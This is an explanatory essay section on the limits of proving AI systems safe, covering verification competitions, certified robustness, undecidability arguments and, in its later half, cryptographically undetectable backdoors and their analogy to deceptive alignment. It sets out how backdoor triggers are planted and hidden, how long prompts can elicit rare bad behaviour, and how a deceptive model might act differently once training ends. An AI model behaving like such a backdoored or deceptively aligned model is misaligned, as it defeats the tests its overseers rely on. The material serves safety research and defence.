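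### Writing down what must not happen

A verifier needs a mathematical formula that defines failure, and engineers can write one for some systems. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the situation and scores five possible pieces of advice. The formula can give a range for each number and specify which advice counts as a failure within those ranges.

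Properties about language are harder to specify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test problem based on people asking a chatbot whether it is human. Researchers reworded each question in many ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then had to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box as that kind of question. The proof covers only the box, so a new rewording may fall outside it, and some points inside may not correspond to any sentence.

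Nobody has a formula for "no catastrophe". In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, but a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction may emerge later. A predicate defined only on the request and the answer cannot account for a fact nobody knows yet. Großmann suggests judging the system by what was knowable at the time, as courts do in negligence cases. This is fairer to the system, but somebody would still have to turn "knowable at the time" into a formula.

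In a discussion of Christiano's 2018 essay on worst-case guarantees, Rohin Shah said that the specification problem seemed like a deal-breaker for verification unless other methods helped. Christiano had written that this was his first impression too, and he offered three ways around the problem. The first uses a trusted model of a human overseer as the specification. This model can be slow because developers would need it only during verification. The second builds up trusted overseers step by step, with each verified model helping to check the next. The third replaces the written specification with a catastrophe detector that evaluates an adversary's attacks, as in relaxed adversarial training, and a proof that no attack succeeds serves as the certificate. Christiano found none of these satisfactory on its own.

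Nobody has proved that catastrophe is impossible to specify, so a better idea could remove this obstacle. It is still the most serious obstacle to guarantees against open-ended harm, because faster computers and better proof methods would not help people specify catastrophe.

### Why checking every input takes so long

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and, according to Großmann, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means the problem is in general as hard as 3-SAT, the logic puzzle from the previous section.

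The reason is that a small network can contain a 3-SAT formula. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "*x*<sub>1</sub> is true, or *x*<sub>3</sub> is false, or *x*<sub>4</sub> is true" becomes one unit:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_3-x_1-x_4)$$

This unit outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up such units gives the number of failed clauses. An input such as 0.5 would be a way to cheat, since setting every variable to 0.5 makes every clause appear to hold. Two more units for each variable prevent this:

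$$\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

The result is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. The property "no input makes both totals zero" is true exactly when the formula has no solution, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition uses 100 such networks to test verifiers because the right answers are known in advance.

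Practical verifiers avoid most of the work by calculating the range of values each unit can output. Suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can conclude only that the sum is at most 2. It then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the same holds with the units swapped. A network with *n* units can require up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, but good verifiers find ranges tight enough to skip nearly all of them.

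In the 2026 competition, the main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple verifier settled 46 percent. These shares depend heavily on which problems people submitted, and almost a third of the problems came from the sentence test, where the networks have only about 4,000 weights. The table shows the range of network sizes.

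| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice stays within stated limits |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the label |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to some or all pixels don't alter the label |

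Language models are built on transformers, and the transformers in the competition are about 100,000 times smaller than a language model with eight billion weights. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Großmann cites a 2026 result that verifying even simple properties of an idealized kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

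Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition's organizers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed tool. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the real network runs on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every verifier to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

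Verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but this result applies to the whole class and doesn't determine how hard any particular network is to verify. Verifiers solve in seconds many problems that would take longer than the age of the universe by brute force. The networks they can handle are still much smaller than language models, but that gap comes from the limits of current tools, so it could shrink.

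### What robustness costs

Networks that are easy to certify are usually less accurate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change would alter the label. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with recent methods for provable robustness. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories.

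| Images and largest change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
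| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so these networks sacrifice a lot of ordinary accuracy too. Part of the shortfall in certified accuracy comes from the verifier. For the wide network in the second row, the share of images that are really safe from small changes could be between 60.3 and 74.6 percent, because the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on each of the images it left undecided.

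Randomized smoothing is a way to certify networks that are too large for these verifiers. Instead of classifying an image once, the software adds random noise to it many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for this procedure. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*<sub>*A*</sub> the probability of the most common label and *p*<sub>*B*</sub> the probability of the runner-up. The label cannot change as long as the image moves by less than

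$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The proof uses the fact that moving the image by a distance *R* can lower the first of these numbers and raise the second by at most *R*/*σ* each. The two labels can't change places until these changes add up to the gap between the two numbers.

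If *σ* is 0.5, *p*<sub>*A*</sub> is 99 percent and *p*<sub>*B*</sub> is 1 percent, then *R* is about 1.16. *R* is a distance across the whole image, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread the change evenly over 150,000 pixel values could alter each by only 0.003, less than one of 255 brightness steps. More noise can certify larger changes, but it also hides what is in the picture. The certificate covers every nearby image, but it holds only with high confidence because the software has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, *R* can't exceed about 3.8*σ* at 99.9 percent confidence.

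Requiring robustness can reduce accuracy even with unlimited computing power. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues analyzed a problem of this kind in 2018. Suppose a label is +1 or −1, and one clear clue matches it 90 percent of the time. There are also 10,000 faint clues, each equal to 0.05 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the faint clues gives the wrong label less than once in three million cases. But an attacker who can shift every clue by 0.1 can change the 0.05 to −0.05 in each faint clue, which makes their average almost always wrong. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore the faint clues and is limited to 90 percent accuracy.

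Robustness can also require more training data than ordinary accuracy. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described a problem where one training example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input. That square root is about 390 for an image with 150,000 pixel values.

These trade-offs have been proven only for particular problems. If the categories are far apart, one classifier can be both accurate and robust. The results therefore do not rule out Christiano's hope of avoiding disasters by a wide margin.

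### Prompts that bring out bad behavior

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives a separate theoretical argument about language models. It proves that, under certain assumptions, any bad behavior that training has made rare but not removed can be brought out by some prompt.

They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, *P*<sub>−</sub>, and a well-behaved one, *P*<sub>+</sub>:

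$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight *α* is the share of the bad component before any prompt. Training can make *α* tiny, but an attacker can raise the bad component's weight by writing a prompt in its style. Each sentence is evidence about which component is producing the text, and the model updates the weights accordingly. If an average sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by *e*<sup>*β*</sup>, *n* sentences multiply them by *e*<sup>*βn*</sup>, so any starting weight above zero eventually becomes large.

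The slides for a talk on *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* give the result for answers that are either good or bad. After a prompt of *n* sentences, the share of good answers is below

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\beta n-\ln(1/\alpha)}}$$

If *α* is one in a million and *β* is 1, then 20 sentences reduce the share of good answers to about 0.2 percent. If the bad component is another million times rarer, about 34 sentences have the same effect. Training that only makes bad behavior rarer is therefore a weak defense against long prompts. Wolf and colleagues used the same method to write prompts that misaligned real models from the LLaMA family. They also extended the theorem to models with a protective opening prompt, to conversations, and to systems that choose the best of several answers, though some of these cases require an added assumption.

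The result assumes that the two components remain distinguishable by at least *β* however long the prompt gets. If the bad component starts to sound like the good one after five sentences, further sentences provide no more evidence and the attack stops making progress. The bad component must also be clearly bad on average, the prompt must fit into the model's input, and the weights must stay fixed. According to the slides, methods that change the model while it runs, such as steering its activations, might get around the theorem. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a separate filter could still block the prompt or the answer.

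The theorem is sound, but "any behavior with a nonzero probability" is a misleading summary of it. Language models give nearly every text some tiny probability, but those texts don't necessarily all belong to stable components that a prompt can strengthen. How well the mixture describes a particular model has to be tested. The LLaMA tests support it for some behaviors, and the long history of successful jailbreaks is consistent with it.

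### From "no general procedure" to "no safe system"

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that nobody can verify alignment at all. Most rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians don't know whether it is. No gatekeeper can certify every safe program, because that would require a way to settle every question of this kind, which is impossible. Unsafe programs are easier to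 identify, because the gatekeeper can run them until they open the safe.

Pérez-Acle notes that the theorem rules out a gatekeeper that approves all safe programs and no unsafe ones, but allows one that approves some safe programs and rejects everything else. Hard cases were also rare among random programs. About 1.6 percent of the 2.2 million tested were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe. The difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the gatekeeper.

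In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can verify alignment for an arbitrary AI, but conclude that developers should build systems from parts they have already proved safe. They add that an ordinary network always finishes its calculation. If its input has *L* bits, a computer could in principle check all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs, so the problem is impractical but not undecidable. Adding a filter that checks every output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default takes less computation. The filtered system is aligned by construction, but only if somebody can write the function that judges the outputs.

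*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues for a much stronger conclusion, that no system general enough to count as AGI can be certified. Limiting the system to finite hardware doesn't help, according to the paper, because no procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be verified at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can determine whether the system will still be safe after it next changes itself. On this argument, only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

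This last step goes too far. Suppose an AI rewrites itself every night, but a fixed program that it cannot alter deletes a launch code from everything it sends. The property "never sends the launch code" holds after every rewrite, even though the AI's behavior keeps changing. Rice's theorem shows that no method works for all self-modifying systems, but a simple proof works for this one. Gumbau Mezquita counts shields like this fixed program as a sacrifice of generality or of some other advantage. But if every system with a provable limit counts as less than fully general, the conclusion follows mostly from the definition.

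*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) concludes that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the engineering sense. One argument is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for proving that no counterexample exists. That result concerns the hardest networks in a class. ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks for a safety-critical task, is a counterexample to the broader conclusion, since verifiers have proved properties of these networks.

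Yao also argues that safe networks have "measure zero", so that training would practically never find one. The proof assumes that a tiny change of weights can always make a safe network unsafe, which is false in general. For example, if a network's output is a single weight *w* times an input between 0 and 1, and outputs above 1 are unsafe, then every weight below 1 is safe and stays safe after a small enough change. Yao's own simulation found that 0.372 percent of 50,000 random policies had a hazard probability below 1 percent, which is rare but not zero. Rarity among random networks is also a poor guide to what training can find. Engineers can build circuits that multiply numbers correctly, for example, even though very few random circuits do.

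Yao argues for focusing on worst cases because a capable AI with bad aims will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to consider the worst *inputs*, as in the earlier sections on optimization and hostile models. But the complexity theorems are about the worst *networks*. Developers choose which network to train, and they have no reason to choose one that has a logic puzzle hidden in it, though an attacker who tampers with the training might choose one.

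Großmann acknowledges this limit and says that the hardness results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The essay still concludes that alignment is "not solvable", meaning that nobody can guarantee it across open-ended conditions. This conclusion is reasonable given the evidence so far, but it rests more on the specification problem and the record of failed defenses than on the theorems.

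### Making the proof easier

How hard a network is to verify depends on how it is built as well as what it computes. For example, Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a tool in the competition that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. Developers can also make networks easier to verify by using one of several training methods that keep the calculated ranges narrow, which is how Kaulen obtained the certified accuracies above.

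Choosing a property that the network satisfies by a wide margin also makes the proof easier. In the earlier example, proving that ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) stays below 1.5 required two cases, but proving that it stays below 5 requires no case split because the first rough calculation gives a limit of 2.

Shah and Christiano disagreed about how much this would help. Shah pointed out that verifiers usually assume they can check the specification quickly and as often as they need, whereas consulting a human overseer, or a model of one, takes much more time or compute. He expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model, with a larger gap in more complex environments. Christiano replied that this need not be so if the property is easy and the task is hard. If almost any network could satisfy the property after a small adjustment, while the task takes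 nearly all of the network's capacity, verification might add little to the resources needed for training. Shah agreed that his objection did not always hold. Nobody has shown that "never deliberately causes a catastrophe" is an easy property in this sense, so Christiano's reply does not yet provide a way to verify it.

Guaranteed Safe AI, the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, moves the proof from the network to its actions. A verifier checks a proposed action or plan against a world model and a safety specification, so nobody has to understand how the network came up with it. Control engineers already do something similar on a small scale. Let *C* be a set of safe states, *π*(*s*) the action that a controller takes in state *s*, and *f* the rule that gives the next state. If the verifier can prove that

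$$\text{for all } s\in C:\quad f(s,\pi(s))\in C$$

then a system that starts in *C* stays there forever, because each step leads to another safe state. The 2026 competition included such problems for controllers whose state consists of two to six numbers.

The guarantee applies to the real world only as far as *f* describes it accurately. In one of the competition's problems, the rule for how a small drone moves is itself a neural network trained to imitate the drone's physics. A proof about that network does not guarantee how the drone will behave in a gust of wind that was absent from the network's training data. For an AI that advises governments or runs a company, *f* would have to describe how people and institutions react. Guaranteed Safe AI is therefore promising for machines with well-understood physics but much less promising for open-ended work with people.

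AI can also help write the proofs and build verifiers. In 2026, AI systems wrote very large mathematical proofs that computers could check line by line. The runner-up in the competition, Vibecheck, is a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it. This is strong evidence that proofs are coming to require little human labor. But when an AI proves a famous theorem, mathematicians have already agreed on the statement to be proved. For AI safety, people would have to supply that statement, and a flawless proof of the wrong one would give false confidence.

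### Whether to keep a standard that nobody can meet

If no large general-purpose model can meet the worst-case standard, one might argue for dropping it. A test that every model fails can't be used to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and companies may ignore it. Researchers could work on lowering real failure rates instead of attempting impossible proofs.

The answer is that developers can apply the standard to one task at a time. Pérez-Acle describes what a gatekeeper needs for this. Let *O* be the programs that it must approve, *P* all the safe ones and *A* those that it does approve. It is enough that

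$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P$$

The gatekeeper may reject safe programs as long as it approves everything in *O* and nothing unsafe. Linux has such a gatekeeper, eBPF, which admits an extension only if it can prove that the extension is safe. People therefore lose some harmless programs. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with tiny machines, the simplest safe list approved 72 percent of the safe machines with three states but only 47 percent of those with five.

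Navaie treats a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive serious attempts to refute it. On this view, failing to prove a claim leaves it unsupported but doesn't show that the system is dangerous. The engineering assistant might meet this standard for footbridges, where engineers can write down the load limits and a verifier can check each design. If nobody can state what property it must satisfy to control a dam, the developer has to find other strong evidence or keep a person operating the gates.

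## Backdoors that no test can find

A dishonest developer can deliberately make a model hard to check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, and for a fee it tells applicants how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

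The bank's ability to find a backdoor depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, it can only submit applications and read the answers, while white-box access also lets it read the model's weights. A backdoor is undetectable at a given level of access if no efficient program with that access can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" excludes searches whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

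### A trigger that only its owner can write

The company can build such a backdoor from digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to produce a signature for each message, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check whether a signature matches a message. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The company treats one part of each application as a message *m* and the rest, such as the last digits of several numbers, as a possible signature *z*. It then adds a signature check to the honest model *h*, which answers 1 or −1:

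$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases}-h(m,z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To reverse a rejection, the company signs *m* and writes the signature into *z*.

A tester who finds an input on which the two models differ has found a valid signature without the secret key, so an efficient way to detect the backdoor by queries would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. If signatures have 256 bits and each message has one valid signature, a tester who guessed a billion times a second for the age of the universe would have about four chances in 10<sup>51</sup> of finding one.

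The proof works for any training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also assumes they exist. As with the factors of RSA-2048, a model can check the trigger but testers can't supply it. The difference is that somebody can produce new triggers at will.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the signature check is plainly visible in the weights, so the bank could notice it by reading them. But the bank still couldn't write an input that triggers the backdoor.

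Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that a small change to any single weight has no effect on its answers. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight alone would improve the score. Since no such change affects the rewritten network's score, gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

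### A backdoor in the random numbers

For a restricted class of models, a backdoor can survive even a full inspection of the weights. These models have one hidden layer, and the software draws that layer's weights at random and never trains them. Each unit multiplies the input by its random weights *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, adds a random shift *b*<sub>*i*</sub> and takes a cosine. Training sets only the weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> that each unit gets in the final sum:

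$$h(x)=\text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The attacker picks a secret list of numbers *k* and draws the random weights so that every *g*<sub>*i*</sub> · *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then moves every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign, which flips the answer.

The backdoored weights look like ordinary random draws from a bell curve. Telling the two apart efficiently would require solving lattice problems of the kind that much quantum-resistant encryption relies on. The attacker can use the prescribed training method and data, and tamper only with the random number generator.

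Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the secret *k* by subtracting one from the other. The proof also doesn't apply to most networks, because all their layers are trained. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that this network has another weakness, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool it more effectively than the key does. Their construction avoids this problem and works for deep networks, but it requires a random first layer that shrinks the input and stays frozen during training, later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and inputs made of whole numbers.

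The attacker chooses a secret list *z* of 1s and −1s and draws the first layer *A* so that *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

so the network gives nearly the same output for *x* and *x* + *z*, although the two differ in every position. If the first layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, the attacker can make two outputs closer than anyone else efficiently can by a factor of roughly 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup>, before some smaller corrections. With 10,000 inputs and a first layer of 100 units, that is about 10<sup>30</sup>. Even unlimited computing power can't reliably reveal the tampering when *m* is much smaller than *n*, because honest random layers have such lists too.

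In small trials with 100 inputs, the planted list brought the size of *Az* below one billionth, while three search methods got no lower than 0.03. The trials used a stronger backdoor than the proof of undetectability allows, so a test with unlimited computing power might have detected it.

### The robust model and its twin

Suppose somebody invents a perfect training method, whose classifiers never change their answer when the input changes slightly. If an undetectable backdoor exists for this method, an attacker can produce a twin of the robust classifier *h*. Every input to the twin $\tilde h$ has a close neighbor that gets the opposite answer, yet no efficient test can tell the two classifiers apart. For any efficient certification test *C* that returns 1 for a pass,

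$$\Pr[\,C(h)=1\,]\approx\Pr[\,C(\tilde h)=1\,]$$

A test that passes 99 percent of the robust classifiers also passes about 99 percent of the twins, so a test that never passes a twin must reject nearly all the robust classifiers.

For any training method, digital signatures can be used to build a backdoored twin of the model that testers can't distinguish from the original if they can only send queries. If testers can read the weights, the result covers only model classes that have a white-box undetectable backdoor. This is consistent with the robustness certificates from the verification competition, because those verifiers read the weights of small networks and may take exponential time on hard cases. But no amount of querying can certify the robustness of a model from someone the tester doesn't trust.

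### Obfuscated networks

Cryptographers have a more general way to hide what a program does, using an obfuscator, which rewrites the program so that it still works but its code is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

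*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to general neural networks. The method converts a network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor with other cryptographic tools, obfuscates the circuit and turns the result back into a network. For language models, where an attacker can't alter the last digits of a number unnoticed, the paper borrows ideas from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

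The proof makes the strong assumption that honest developers also obfuscate their finished models. Bogdanov and colleagues call these honest models contrived and the method far from practical. Other researchers have built cryptographic circuits into the weights of transformers, so that no efficient search can find the trigger even with white-box access. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that this falls short of full undetectability. An inspector might see that a model contains such a circuit without being able to trigger it.

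### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor. It may be enough to recognize the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
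3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* at *x*\*, but on no more than a fraction *ε* of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that disagree on a single input and use either one as the original and the other as the backdoored version, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

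With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The number *d* is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is similar to the number of weights. The defender therefore wins almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

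The defender's winning strategy is to train new functions on random inputs labeled by the suspect function, take a vote of their outputs on the given input, and flag the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. Suppose *d* is one million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion. A sample of 200 million inputs has less than a 20 percent chance of including an affected one, and is large enough for the best learning method to err at most 0.5 percent of the time. If the defender trains enough functions, each on a separate sample, it loses at most 1.5 percent of games.

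That learning method takes exponential time, so a realistic defender needs a faster one. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can win if an efficient program can learn every function in the class from examples. But an efficient defender does hardly better than chance if the class contains every circuit of reasonable size and both one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

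The attacker in that proof starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. After the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer everywhere except at the trigger and reveals nothing about the answer there. The backdoored circuit contains this key and a reversed answer for the trigger. Obfuscation hides that the circuit treats one input differently, and the defender can't work out what the answer at the trigger should have been.

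Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. Suppose the original tree reaches its answer for *x*\* after *a* questions and the backdoored tree after *b*. Every input that matches *x*\* on all those questions gets different answers from the two trees, so if inputs are uniformly random,

$$\varepsilon\ge 2^{-(a+b)}$$

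A rare backdoor therefore needs an unusually long path in at least one of the trees. In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of following a path of 30 or more questions. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, where the defender can detect it just by counting the questions.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses how the function reached its answer. The defense doesn't carry over easily to other kinds of function. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on just one input, in which every gate receives only common patterns even when the trigger is present.

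### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

Suppose the right answer is always twice the input, but a backdoored model returns 100 for the input 5. A user who wants the answer for 5 can ask about 1 and 3 instead, get 2 and 6, and extend the line to 10. With many input variables, the user picks two random points on a line through the input, chosen so that each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary random input. If the attacker has altered the model's answers on only a few inputs, these points will rarely be among them. The user can repeat the process and take the median to handle the cases where they are.

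The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables *n*, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about *n* examples. But the basic method can magnify small errors in the model by a factor of about *n*. For polynomials of degree *d*, the factor is roughly (*nd*²)<sup>*d*</sup>, which is 16 million for 1,000 variables and degree 2.

The user only has to check the model's average accuracy on random samples and doesn't have to trust the model. Security rests on an assumption about the world, that the right answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a few other simple kinds of function. That may be reasonable for some prediction problems, but nobody has shown anything similar for the questions people ask a chatbot.

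Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, assumes less about the right answers but more about the attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that it neutralizes a backdoor if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that someone who supplies the model can corrupt its answers on all inputs near a chosen one without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy.

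### Whether ordinary training could do this

All of these theorems involve an attacker who plants the backdoor. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies them to a model that nobody has tampered with by treating the training process as the attacker. The deceptively aligned model takes the place of the backdoored one, and the trigger is any sign that training is over.

The theorems limit any black-box assurance, whatever produced the model. The signature backdoor proves that a model can pass every feasible query test and still misbehave whenever someone chooses to trigger it. Clean test results therefore can't support a worst-case claim by themselves, and outside evaluators with only query access should not make one. The theorems don't establish how likely a model is to behave this way. They also don't undermine high-probability guarantees on a stated distribution, because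 the triggers are far too rare to affect them.

The opposing view is that gradient descent doesn't produce cryptographic backdoors. ARC itself thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as its obfuscated circuit. The strongest support comes from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), which considers attackers who can plant a trigger only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples installs the trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't get into the model this way.

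Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number at one secret position was large. In the other, it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Trigger rule, with 10,000 trigger examples | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
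|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models partly memorized the examples of the weighted sum but never learned the rule. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, the defender's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the attacker's.

This is good evidence that training on examples won't install a cryptographic trigger. But in deceptive alignment, no training example would show the harmful behavior, so a defender would have no labels from which to learn the trigger. Kaneko's defender needs labeled examples, which may be hard to get even for planted backdoors. A capable model also wouldn't need a signature check in its weights. A model that can multiply can check a pair of factors, and one that can run software can check a signature,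 so training would only have to give it a reason to check.

Bogdanov and colleagues also found cryptographic hardness in networks that nobody has attacked. Every honestly trained network of the kind they study contains pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, but no efficient algorithm can find them. These networks would fail a worst-case standard that forbids such pairs, though nobody could exhibit the failure. In an honest network, the pairs are accidents of the random weights, nobody holds a key to them, and they have no connection to any harmful aim. They are therefore a much smaller problem for a standard that forbids only deliberate failures than for guarantees over every possible input.

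ARC still worries that a trained network might be obfuscated in a looser sense. People understand very little of how most networks work inside, so a deceptive model's trigger could be hard to spot even if no cryptography hides it. The defenses that win ARC's game offer little reassurance here, because a deceptive model's trigger isn't random, and training new models to vote on its answers could produce more deceptive models.

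### Watching the training process

ARC proposes giving the defender more information. In the obfuscated circuit example, a defender with the original secret key could compute the right answer for the trigger and see that the circuit's answer was wrong. The developer of a trained network has comparable information in the training data and a record of how every weight changed.

To estimate rare failures, ARC hopes to build an explanation of a network during training. A later overview of ARC's research gives obfuscation as the reason for starting then. If someone could obfuscate the weights, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The overview acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. It also describes mechanistic anomaly detection, a hoped-for tool that would flag answers that look good but that the model reached for the wrong reasons.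 Nobody has yet stated this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture.

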